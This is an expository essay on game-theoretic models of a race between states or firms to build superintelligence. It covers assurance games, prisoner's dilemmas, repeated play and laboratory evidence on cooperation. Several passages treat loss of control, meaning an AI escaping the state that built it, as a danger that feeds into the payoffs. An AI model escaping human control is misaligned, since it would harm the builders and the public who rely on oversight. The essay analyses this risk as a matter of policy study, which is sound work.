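In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to show, without estimating P(doom), that a race between states is an assurance game. They take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should also expect three dangers.

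The first danger is war. Superintelligence could give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that power's ability to retaliate. A rival that expected this would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The second is loss of control. An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. The rapid leap in capability needed for such an advantage would leave little time to work out how to control the AI. The third danger, which remains even if the first two are avoided, is that whoever controlled the system would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. An American project meant to defend liberal democracy could therefore end it.

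This argument is a strong reply to people who insist that the prize for coming first is huge but ignore the cost of catastrophe, because the same assumption makes both large. It is less relevant to someone who expects AI to bring gradual commercial or military gains. It also doesn't prove that c is larger than m, only that both are large. Katzke and Futerman rely on their judgment of how severe the three dangers are to conclude that c is larger.

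The third danger, unlike the others, falls mainly on the country that races. In the running example with c = 25, a 6-point loss for racers only would lower q* from 64% to 40%. Adding the same 6 points to the shared loss would lower q* only to 52%. The private loss has a larger effect because a country can avoid it by restraining even when its rival races. But the people who decide whether to race may be the ones who would hold the new power, and they might count that power as a gain.

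Katzke and Futerman describe how a state might race to survive, despite the danger. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that cares only about its survival considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it takes the 10% risk. With that risk, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. If war and other dangers raised the risk of its own project to 40%, 60% confidence would be enough.

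They go on to argue that the race is a trust dilemma, or assurance game, but their payoff table shows a different game if the row player's payoff is listed first, as is usual. Both players get 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. When only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector 0. Cooperating is then better even against a defector, because 2 is more than 1, so the game is Harmony. Swapping the 2 and the 0 gives the assurance game they describe, so the table probably contains a slip. The difference matters because neither state in Harmony would need assurance about the other, and Katzke and Futerman devote much of their paper to how states could provide it.

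They say that the confidence a state needs falls as the gap between the two equilibria widens, and that verification could therefore be far from perfect, because a race to superintelligence would be so much worse than restraint. In the two-prize model, the formula for q* supports this if the gap widens because c grows, but not if it widens because defeat becomes worse. With c = 25, suppose that losing to a rival that raced lowered a country's payoff by another 20 points. A country that restrained alone would lose 70% of the time, so S would fall by 14 points to 5. If both raced, each would lose half the time, so P would fall by 10 points to 25. The gap between the equilibria would grow from 25 points to 35, but q* would rise from 64% to 69%. A decisive military advantage makes defeat worse and loss of control more dangerous, so it could raise or lower the required confidence.

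*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a post on a personal blog, defends the opposite view, that the AGI race is a permanent prisoner's dilemma. The post argues that overfishing also starts as a prisoner's dilemma, but as fish become scarce, a defector has less to take and everyone can see the damage. The prize for AGI does not shrink in this way. The first to get it may win for good, leaving no later round in which to punish them, and a rival's safety failures are mostly hidden from outsiders. The post allows one exception, which is similar to the other models. A racer gets the prize only by keeping control of the AI, so if racing makes that much less likely, the payoff from racing alone falls and the game moves towards a stag hunt.

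The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the racers believe, because belief in a first-mover prize can make them race even if the prize is not real. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and note that differing perceptions could change each country's choice. In the running example, a country that puts c at 10 will race whatever its rival does. A rival that puts c at 25 would prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but it will also race if it knows what the first country believes.

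## Unequal rivals and more than two players

Even rivals who agree about the danger can face different games if one of them is ahead. The leader gains little from cutting corners on safety because it will probably win anyway, while a rival that is behind may see no other way to win.

### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

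Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, where µ measures how much capability matters. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It increases with µ, because lowering safety helps a team less when capability matters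 more.

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With µ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader also takes risks when it learns that a rival is close behind. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. A leader that is only 0.2 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 20%.

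Armstrong and colleagues found two exceptions. When enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among many teams is rarely weak.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead makes victory very likely. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because rivals who can see that they are far apart in capability compete less.

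One of their examples is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. When it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

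### When the leader and the laggard face different games

In both of these models, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow it to be much worse. They imagine two states that each choose whether to race to superintelligence or to pause, which is their term for restraint. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, there is no danger. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control. Winning safely is worth 1, and four quantities determine everything else:

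- Δ is the capability gap, or how far the leader is ahead. It is 0 if the states are evenly matched.
- W is the winner's advantage, a number from 0 to 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W. (In Papenhausen's model, W was the payoff from winning.)
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, so C = 2 means that it is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Unlike the shared catastrophe cost c, it has not yet been multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe.
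- σ is technological uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in their equations, so σ really measures how much luck affects which one.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the other state pauses is equivalent to gaining 0.15 in capability. With σ = 0.1, that raises an evenly matched state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

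Each state has two thresholds for C. Above its cooperation threshold, it pauses if its rival pauses. Above its unilateral-break threshold, it pauses even if its rival races. Let r be the risk from racing (0.15 here), and let ℓ be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The thresholds are:

cooperation: C = (W/r) × (1 − exp(−r/σ)) × ℓ − 1

unilateral break: C = ((1 − r)W/r) × (exp(r/σ) − 1) × ℓ − 1

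With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the two thresholds for C are about 5.18ℓ − 1 and 19.73ℓ − 1. For evenly matched states ℓ is 0.5, so the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 1.6, an assurance game from 1.6 to 8.9, and Harmony above 8.9. The payoffs imply that the required confidence q* falls from 79% at C = 2 to 48% at C = 3 and 20% at C = 5.

Harmony is possible because a state that pauses makes everyone a little safer even if its rival races. The pausing state still wins 18% of the time, and no catastrophe occurs when it does. In the RAND model, one side's restraint made nobody safer if the other side raced.

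A lead lowers the leader's thresholds and raises the laggard's:

| Capability gap (Δ) | Leader pauses if laggard does | Leader pauses regardless | Laggard pauses if leader does | Laggard pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C above 0.4 | C above 4.3 | C above 2.8 | C above 13.4 |
| 0.3 | at any C | at any C | C above 3.9 | C above 17.8 |

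With Δ = 0.3 and C = 2, the leader has a 95% chance of winning if both states pause. If the laggard races alone, its chance of winning rises from 5% to 18%, and its expected payoff from 0.05 to 0.10. Racing in response would lower the leader's payoff from 0.76 to 0.51, because the leader would probably win and then face the 15% risk itself. The leader is therefore in Harmony, since it does better by pausing whatever the laggard does, while the laggard is in a prisoner's dilemma, since it does better by racing whatever the leader does.

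Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" after the outcomes that are stable:

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Trust, both pause or both race, as in an assurance game.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, as in the example above.

Preemption also covers some games that are not prisoner's dilemmas. With Δ = 0.1 and C = 2, the leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races whatever the leader does. The leader therefore races too, and should do so even if the laggard promises to pause.

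A lead can also make restraint easier. With Δ = 0.3 and C = 6, the laggard would pause only if the leader did, and the leader pauses regardless. Mutual restraint is therefore the only equilibrium, and the laggard can count on the leader to pause if it understands the leader's payoffs. As the gap grows, the range in which both states need assurance shrinks, and it disappears at a gap of about 0.13.

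Even in the Subversion example, both states could gain from a deal. The laggard gains about 0.05 by racing, while the leader loses about 0.19, so the leader could offer the laggard something worth between those two amounts to pause. *The IAEA Solution* studies such a pact, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

The laggard's gain is also so small that a modest cost of racing, which the model leaves out, would cancel it. That may explain why weak states often stay out of races. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard with low capability avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention Argentina and Brazil, which could build nuclear weapons but do not risk a race. How people behave when they fall behind is a separate question. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised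 AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' position in the race affected their choices.

### The assumed 15% and the missing middle option

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. In an earlier survey, the estimated risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. These forecasts cover advanced AI in general, but the model requires an estimate of the danger that racing adds to a project that would otherwise be perfectly safe.

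The same 15% also sets how much speed a state gains by racing, but a project that takes twice the risk may not gain twice the speed. The table shows where evenly matched states are in an assurance game in two cases, one in which the speed gain changes with risk, as in the model, and one in which it stays at 0.15.

| Risk from racing | Speed gain changes with risk | Speed gain stays at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
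| 5% | C from 2.9 to 5.2 | C from 6.8 to 32 |
| 15% | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| 30% | C from 0.6 to 21 | C from 0.3 to 3.1 |

With a fixed speed gain and C = 5, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if racing carries a 5% risk, an assurance game at 15% and Harmony at 30%. The conclusion that a moratorium could serve each state's interests therefore depends on the size of this risk, which nobody has measured.

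The result also depends on limiting states to two options, a complete pause or a 15% risk. At C = 2, an evenly matched state gets 0.50 if both pause and 0.45 if it alone races, so it pauses. But if it could cut fewer corners and take only a 5% risk, it would get 0.53, and mutual restraint would no longer be an equilibrium. If states can choose any level of risk, C must be above 4, rather than 1.6, for neither to be tempted to cheat a little.

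Roussel and colleagues argue that a choice between two options is closer to how governments decide, and they leave a third option for future work. The two-option assumption suits a ban with a clear boundary better than a promise to be careful, which a state can keep to many degrees.

### Confidence in several rivals

In the running example with c = 25, a developer needs 64% confidence that its one rival will restrain. Suppose instead that it has five rivals, that one racer is enough to expose everyone to the full danger, and that it still needs 64% confidence that nobody else will race. If the rivals decide independently, it must be about 91% confident in each, because the fifth root of 0.64 is about 0.91. If it were 80% confident in each, it would be only 33% confident in all five.

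The rivals' choices may not be independent. The same evidence or treaty might lead all five to show restraint or all five to race. In the extreme case, where they always act alike, the developer needs only 64% confidence that the group will show restraint.

The developer also needs less confidence in each rival if restraint by most of them is enough. It must be about 75% confident in each if four of the five have to restrain, and 58% if three do. But a lower requirement can also give it a reason to race. If three are enough and all five restrain, the developer's own restraint may add nothing to anyone's safety. This kind of free riding isn't possible when everyone must take part. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* is named after a similar effect.

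### Critical mass

The danger often grows gradually with the number of racers. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied choices of this kind, in which each person's payoff depends on how many others make the same choice. In his first example, an ice hockey player admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he went without one because the other players did. He thought nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.

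Schelling distinguished two numbers. The first, k, is the size of the smallest group that gains by showing restraint together while everyone else carries on. The second, the critical mass, is the larger number at which restraint becomes the best choice for everyone else too.

For example, imagine eleven developers whose payoffs change in equal steps between those of the assurance game in the second table.

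| Others who restrain | Payoff from restraining | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 35 |
| 4 | 35.4 | 41.4 |
| 6 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| 7 | 47.7 | 46.2 |
| 10 | 60 | 51 |

If five developers restrain, each gets 35.4, slightly more than the 35 it would get if all eleven raced, so k is 5. But each of the five could get 41.4 by leaving, so they need a binding agreement. If eight restrain, each gets 47.7 and would get only 46.2 by leaving. The three outsiders also do better by joining, so eight developers are enough to bring in the rest without enforcement.

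If a single racer is enough to expose everyone to the full danger, restraint by only some of the racers does not reduce it, so restraint is worthwhile only if all of them take part.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the first table, by contrast, restraint is never an individual developer's best choice, however many others take part. If eight of the eleven developers restrained together, each of the eight would get 52.2, compared with 50 if everyone raced, but any one of them could get 61.2 by leaving.

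Suppose these eight form a bloc that decides as one, and the other three form another. Whatever the other bloc does, the large bloc does better by showing restraint, because its members protect one another, and the small bloc does better by racing. Schelling noted that two coalitions of unequal size can face different games in this way. Here the difference comes from size alone, since all eleven developers have the same payoffs.

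Real developers would also differ in how many others must hold back before they will. In a group of six, suppose the first will hold back alone, the second if one other does, the third if two others do, and so on. Once the first holds back, the second will follow, then the third, until all six are holding back. If the first also needed one other to go before it, nobody would start, even though the other five would be as willing as before.

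A middle option can help here, even though it undermined the pause in Roussel and colleagues' model. Schelling described a third choice that is attractive when few people take part and raises participation to the point where people prefer the best choice. A modest safety measure that puts little burden on a developer might do this, if it makes stricter restraint by others more worthwhile.

### Firms inside states

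Companies build most advanced AI, so a race between states often includes a race between their companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports simulated races between companies alone, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. Companies were especially likely to race each other when governments gave them broad autonomy and ignored the risks.

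These nested games can be of different kinds. Two American companies might be in a prisoner's dilemma with each other while the United States and China are in an assurance game. A law could solve the companies' dilemma by stopping both from racing, but the American government might not pass it unless it expected China to restrain its own companies. Without the law, the companies would keep racing, and China might take this as evidence that the United States had chosen to race.

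Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational actor and acknowledge that this leaves out domestic politics. A party facing an election within four years may prefer a quick success to a policy that would serve the country better in the long run. The party's payoffs could make the race a prisoner's dilemma even if the country's interests would make it an assurance game.

A rival state therefore has to judge both whether a government intends to show restraint and whether its companies will comply. Suppose it is 85% confident in the government and, if the government keeps its word, 90% confident in each of three companies independently. Its confidence that the whole country will show restraint is then 62%, just below the 64% it needs in the running example. Either complete trust in the government or 95% confidence in each company would raise its overall confidence to 73%.

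## How repeated play turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game

In the models so far, each side chooses once and cannot respond to its rival's choice. Real developers choose repeatedly, so a developer that races today may face a racing rival from then on. Game theorists call this prospect the shadow of the future. It can make restraint worthwhile even for a developer that would exploit a restrained rival if they met only once.

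### From one round to many

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma from the first table repeatedly, with T = 66, R = 60, P = 50 and S = 34. A round is the time a developer needs to see its rival's move and respond. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is five if δ is 0.8.

Each developer picks one of two plans. Under grim trigger, it restrains until its rival races once, and races forever after. Under the other plan, it always races. The expected totals are:

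- R/(1 − δ), or 300, for each developer if both follow grim trigger, since neither ever races.
- P/(1 − δ), or 250, for each if both always race.
- T + δP/(1 − δ), or 266, for a developer that always races against grim trigger. It gets T once, and then both race.
- S + δP/(1 − δ), or 234, for the developer that follows grim trigger against it.

| | B follows grim trigger | B always races |
|---|---|---|
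| A follows grim trigger | 300, 300 | 234, 266 |
| A always races | 266, 234 | 250, 250 |

This is an assurance game, although every round is a prisoner's dilemma, because grim trigger and always racing are each the best reply to themselves. The required confidence q*, now the minimum probability that the rival is following grim trigger, is 16/(34 + 16), or 32%.

By racing against grim trigger, A gains T − R, or 6 points, in the first round. It then loses R − P, or 10 points, in each later round, and it can expect δ/(1 − δ) of those. The loss outweighs the gain when

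δ > (T − R)/(T − P),

which is 6/16, or 0.375. Below that, the choice between the two plans is still a prisoner's dilemma.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms traced this argument back to Thomas Hobbes and David Hume. Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever that pays, and replied that nobody would knowingly accept such a person into their society afterwards. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) worked through a numerical example of the reply. With T, R, P and S at 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a 60% chance of another round, the totals become 7, 7.5, 5 and 4, which is a stag hunt. Each player would need 67% confidence that the other will cooperate. Skyrms stressed that repetition changes the problem of cooperation into the stag hunt's problem of trust without solving it.

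Restraint therefore has a second, higher threshold, above which it is also risk-dominant:

δ > 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

In the running example this is 1 − 10/32, or about 0.69. If δ is between 0.375 and 0.69, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but a developer that thinks its rival equally likely to follow either plan should race. Skyrms noted that restraint becomes risk-dominant when another round is likely enough. In *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, from the same year, Spagnolo and Blonski objected that the usual analysis ignores S, the payoff from being cheated. If S fell from 34 to 14, the first threshold would stay at 0.375 but the second would rise to 0.81. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derived a stricter threshold of this kind from a set of axioms and found that it predicted behaviour well in an experiment.

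Grim trigger is only one of infinitely many plans that begin with restraint. Comparing it with always racing is still a useful test, because if any of these plans risk-dominates always racing, grim trigger does too.

### What the folk theorem guarantees

According to the folk theorem, the best-known general result about repeated games, players who are patient enough (δ is high enough) can achieve in equilibrium any feasible average payoff that gives each player more than it could secure alone. The equilibrium is also subgame-perfect, meaning that following the plan remains each player's best choice after any history, even if someone has broken the agreement.

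In the running example, each developer can secure 50 per round by always racing. Restraint in every round gives each of them 60, so the theorem covers mutual restraint. But it also covers a deal in which B always restrains while A races every fourth round. A would then average 61.5 and B 53.5, and a patient enough B would accept this because the alternative is 50. Mutual racing in every round is an equilibrium too, however high δ is, so the theorem shows that restraint is possible but gives no reason to expect it. Friedman and Oprea (2012) point out in *A Continuous Dilemma* that the theorem supports permanent defection just as easily as cooperation.

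The theorem also does not support restraint in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Both players race in that round because no later round can reward restraint. They can foresee this, so restraint in the round before would earn no reward either, and they race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. If each round is an assurance game, as it is when the catastrophe cost c is 25, both players can show restraint throughout, because restraint is a best reply to restraint even in the last round.

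Cooperation does not unravel as completely as the theory predicts. Flood and Dresher's two subjects cooperated often even though they knew there would be a hundred rounds. However, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found significantly more cooperation in games that ended at random than in fixed-length games with the same expected number of rounds. In fixed-length games, cooperation typically collapses near the end.

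### How often people cooperate

The best evidence on whether these thresholds matter comes from laboratory games that continue or end at random after each round. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports an experiment with 266 students at New York University. T, P and S were always 50, 25 and 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48 and δ was 0.5 or 0.75. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games, each with a randomly chosen partner. The table shows how often students cooperated, or restrained, in the first round of a game.

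| R | δ | Required confidence (q*) | Cooperation in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | none is enough | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 81% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 72% | 19% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 38% | 39% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 27% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 16% | 85% |

Cooperation was an equilibrium in every row except the first, but in two of those rows students cooperated on only about a quarter of first moves or fewer. It was risk-dominant in the last three rows, but students usually chose it only in the last two, where they needed at most 27% confidence that the other player would cooperate to make cooperating worthwhile.

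The groups' cooperation rates diverged as players gained experience. Where cooperation was risk-dominant, the rate rose from 47% in games that started within a session's first ten rounds to 71% in those that started after about 110 rounds. The rate fell from 31% to 22% where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and from 29% to 6% where it was not an equilibrium.

The pattern holds beyond this one group of students. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. By their seventh game, subjects cooperated in the first round 56% of the time when cooperation was risk-dominant and 16% when it was not. Cooperation rates were high only when q* was well below 50%.

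These figures describe people who have played the same game many times, and beginners respond much less to the future. For one set of payoffs, the survey's estimates imply that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation from 20% to 81% in players' fifteenth game, but only from 49% to 62% in their first. AI developers get no practice races, so the first-game figures may be the closer comparison. Practice at a similar game may not help either. Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, found that groups who had learned to cooperate in a repeated stag hunt did not keep cooperating when they moved to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, although cooperation could be an equilibrium there too.

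The threshold may change if players can communicate before they choose their plans. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derived a different minimum δ for this case. Where its predictions differed from those of the two standard thresholds, the subjects' behaviour was consistent with the new one.

### When the prize ends the game

In an ordinary repeated game, players receive payoffs in every round. Abraham and colleagues argue that this misses an essential feature of AGI, that it is developed only once. In the model in the second half of their RAND report, two countries choose a pace in each round. With probability δ, AGI does not arrive and the countries choose again. Otherwise it arrives, the game ends, and they receive the one-shot model's payoffs for that round's choices.

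Suppose for now that the countries earn nothing until AGI arrives. A country that races against grim trigger has an advantage for only one round, because its rival races from then on. It therefore collects the first-mover gain m only if AGI arrives in that first round, which has a probability of 1 − δ. But it will suffer the catastrophe cost c whenever AGI arrives, since somebody will be racing at the time. Replacing m with (1 − δ)m in the one-shot formula q* = m/c gives

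q* = (1 − δ)m/c.

With m = 16 and c = 10, the one-shot race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the countries can respond to each other's moves, restraint is an equilibrium when δ exceeds 0.375, and q* is 32% at δ = 0.8. These results match the earlier ones because the payoffs here are the four totals in the earlier table multiplied by 1 − δ.

Repeated play can turn the race into an assurance game only because each country can threaten to respond if the other speeds up. If both countries had to fix their pace at the start and keep to it until AGI arrived, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma however long it lasted.

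Repeated play in effect divides m/c by the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ). The last column of the table assumes that a country needs six months to discover that its rival is racing and to respond.

| δ | Expected rounds until AGI | Required confidence (q*) | Expected wait if a round is six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 16% | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 5 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| 0.69 | 3.2 | 50% | 19 months |
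| 0.5 | 2 | 80% | 1 year |
| 0.375 | 1.6 | 100% | 10 months |
| 0 | 1 | none is enough | 6 months |

Restraint thus becomes harder as countries expect AGI sooner. Two countries that expected AGI in five years might hold back even with little trust in each other. If they instead came to expect it within nine months, they would be back in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even if neither had changed its view of the prizes or the danger. Faster detection makes restraint easier. If the countries could discover and answer a move in three months instead of six, an expected wait of 2.5 years would contain ten rounds instead of five, and q* would fall from 32% to 16%.

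Restraint could break down well before AGI is close. Abraham and colleagues keep δ constant but acknowledge that it may change as technology advances. Suppose both countries knew that δ would stay below 0.375 from a certain date. They would expect racing from that date whatever happened earlier, so the date would act like a known last round. Neither country would then have a reason to hold back in the round before it, or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier round. Uncertainty about the date could prevent this, as a random ending does in laboratory experiments. So could a belief that the danger is larger than the first-mover gain, because restraint would then be an equilibrium even in the final round.

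The model also leaves out two advantages of racing. One is that racing might bring AGI sooner, whereas in the model it changes only who wins. If the chance of AGI arriving in a round doubled from 20% to 40% whenever at least one side raced, a lone racer would be twice as likely to win before its rival could respond, and q* would double from 32% to 64%.

A lasting lead would also raise q*, because a rival's threat to start racing later deters a country only if the rival can still catch up. In the model, a country that races for one round loses its whole advantage as soon as its rival races too. If it instead kept a 55% chance of winning against 45% for its rival, q* would again rise to 64%. At about 60%, q* would be 96%, and above that the race would go back to being a prisoner's dilemma.

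### Earnings along the way

AI developers do earn money before AGI, and governments gain useful technology. Abraham and colleagues therefore add interim returns, which each country receives in every round that ends without AGI. Let R′, T′, P′ and S′ be these returns for the same four outcomes as R, T, P and S. Under grim trigger, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

c + (δ/(1 − δ))(R′ − P′) > (1 − δ)m + δ(T′ − P′).

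The left side is what a country loses when its racing triggers permanent mutual racing. This is the catastrophe cost plus the difference in interim returns between mutual restraint and mutual racing over all the rounds before AGI. The right side is what the country gains in the one round when it races alone, which is the first-mover gain if AGI arrives or the extra interim return if it doesn't. If all interim returns are zero, the condition reduces to c > (1 − δ)m.

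As δ approaches 1, the sum of interim returns outweighs everything else, so Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint can be stable as long as R′ is greater than P′. R′ would be greater if racing meant ruinous spending on computing power or a price war, but not if faster development brought better products and more revenue each year.

A long race can then be harder to restrain than a short one. Suppose mutual racing earns each country 1 point more per round than mutual restraint, and racing alone earns it 2 points more. With m = 16 and c = 10, restraint is an equilibrium only if δ is between about 0.46 and 0.88. Below that range, the chance of winning AGI before the rival can respond is too tempting. Above it, the countries expect so many rounds that the extra points from racing offset much of the loss from a catastrophe. If δ is above 0.91, the race becomes a Deadlock, in which both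 countries prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Distant timelines therefore favour restraint only if the countries give up little by restraining themselves in the meantime.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Grim trigger is a dangerous plan when countries can misread each other. A false report, or a project that a government did not authorise, would end restraint for good. If there is a 20% chance of a false alarm in each round and δ = 0.8, there is a 44% chance that a false alarm starts a race before AGI arrives. Because restraint may not last, it is also worth less from the start, which raises q* from 32% to 58%.

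A more forgiving plan would limit the damage. In the running example, a country gains 6 points by racing against a restrained rival and loses 10 in each round of mutual racing that follows. At δ = 0.8, one round of punishment is enough to deter racing, because the expected loss in the next round is 8 points. At δ = 0.4, it takes three rounds. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, find more generally that the less risky cooperation is, the more forgiving the parties can be. Countries that expect AGI soon are least able to forgive a mistake.

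The best-known forgiving plan is tit-for-tat, in which a player restrains first and then copies its rival's last move. In the survey, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defecting together accounted for most play in 15 of the 17 cases for which researchers had estimated people's plans. But tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect, because after a single mistake, two players who follow it take turns punishing each other when they would do better to stop.

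Researchers have since proposed plans without this flaw. In *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, Breitmoser (2013) describes "Semi-Grim", under which a player cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection and randomises otherwise. This equilibrium survives imperfect monitoring and exists whenever δ is above Blonski and colleagues' threshold. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues propose Payback, which resembles tit-for-tat but can be an equilibrium. They reanalysed an experiment in which the computer sometimes changed a player's intended move, and found that Payback explained most of the behaviour that earlier researchers had attributed to tit-for-tat.

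### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

Grim trigger deters a country from racing only if the country believes its rival would start racing in response, despite the danger. In the RAND model the threat is credible, because a country always gains m by racing against a rival that races.

The strength of the threat to answer racing with racing depends on how much worse a second racer makes matters. Suppose c = 10 for the first racer and the second adds another 10. P falls from 50 to 40, which is still better than the 34 points from restraining alone, so the rival would still respond. Because mutual racing is now much worse, the threat deters more strongly, and q* at δ = 0.8 falls from 32% to about 8%. But if the second racer adds 20 points, the one-shot game is Chicken, and a country would lose 4 points by answering a racer with racing. If its rival knows this, the threat isn't credible,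 and the rival can race without fear of an answer.

A threat may not last, even if it is worth carrying out at first. Once both countries are racing and getting 50 each, both would gain by agreeing to start again and get 60. A country that expects such an agreement has less to fear from racing. Game theorists call a plan renegotiation-proof if the players would never want to abandon it together. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that, in all five of their 2011 treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium, it was also renegotiation-proof by most definitions.

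The punishment has to be one that the injured side would not want to cancel. In the running example, a country that has raced could make amends by restraining for one round while its rival races. In an AI race, this would mean pausing while the rival catches up. The rival gets 66 points in that round instead of 60, so it has no reason to let the offender off. At δ = 0.8, the offender can expect a total of 274 points if it makes amends immediately and 269 if it refuses for a round first, so it accepts. It would have had 300 if it had never raced. However, the offender accepts only if δ is at least 0.62, well above the 0.375 that grim trigger requires. If AGI is close enough to push δ below 0.62, the offender would rather keep racing.

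## What people and language models do in these games

Laboratory games can show how often people choose restraint in a given game, and whether the required confidence q* predicts this. They can't show whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because the experimenter chooses the payoffs and so decides which game people play. The required confidence predicted restraint fairly well in the repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but those players were students who met in pairs and practised the same game dozens of times. The results are less clear for larger groups, for a game presented as an AI race, and for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

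### Large groups and the weakest member

In a minimum-effort game, each member of a group chooses a level of effort, say from 1 to 7, and gets

a × (lowest effort in the group) − b × (own effort),

where a is larger than b and both are positive. This is an assurance game with many players and several degrees of restraint. It resembles a race in which the least careful developer sets the level of danger for everybody.

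Suppose a is 2 and b is 1. Each member gets 7 if everybody chooses 7, and 1 if everybody chooses 1. A member who chooses 7 when another chooses 1 gets −5. Any level that the whole group shares is an equilibrium, because a member who goes higher alone wastes effort, and one who goes lower alone loses more than the effort saved. Now suppose a member is deciding between 7 and 1 and expects each of the others to choose one of those two levels. That member should choose 7 if there is at least a 50% chance that nobody else will choose 1. In general, the threshold is b/a. In a group of ten whose members decide independently, reaching 50% requires about 93% confidence that each of the other nine will choose 7.

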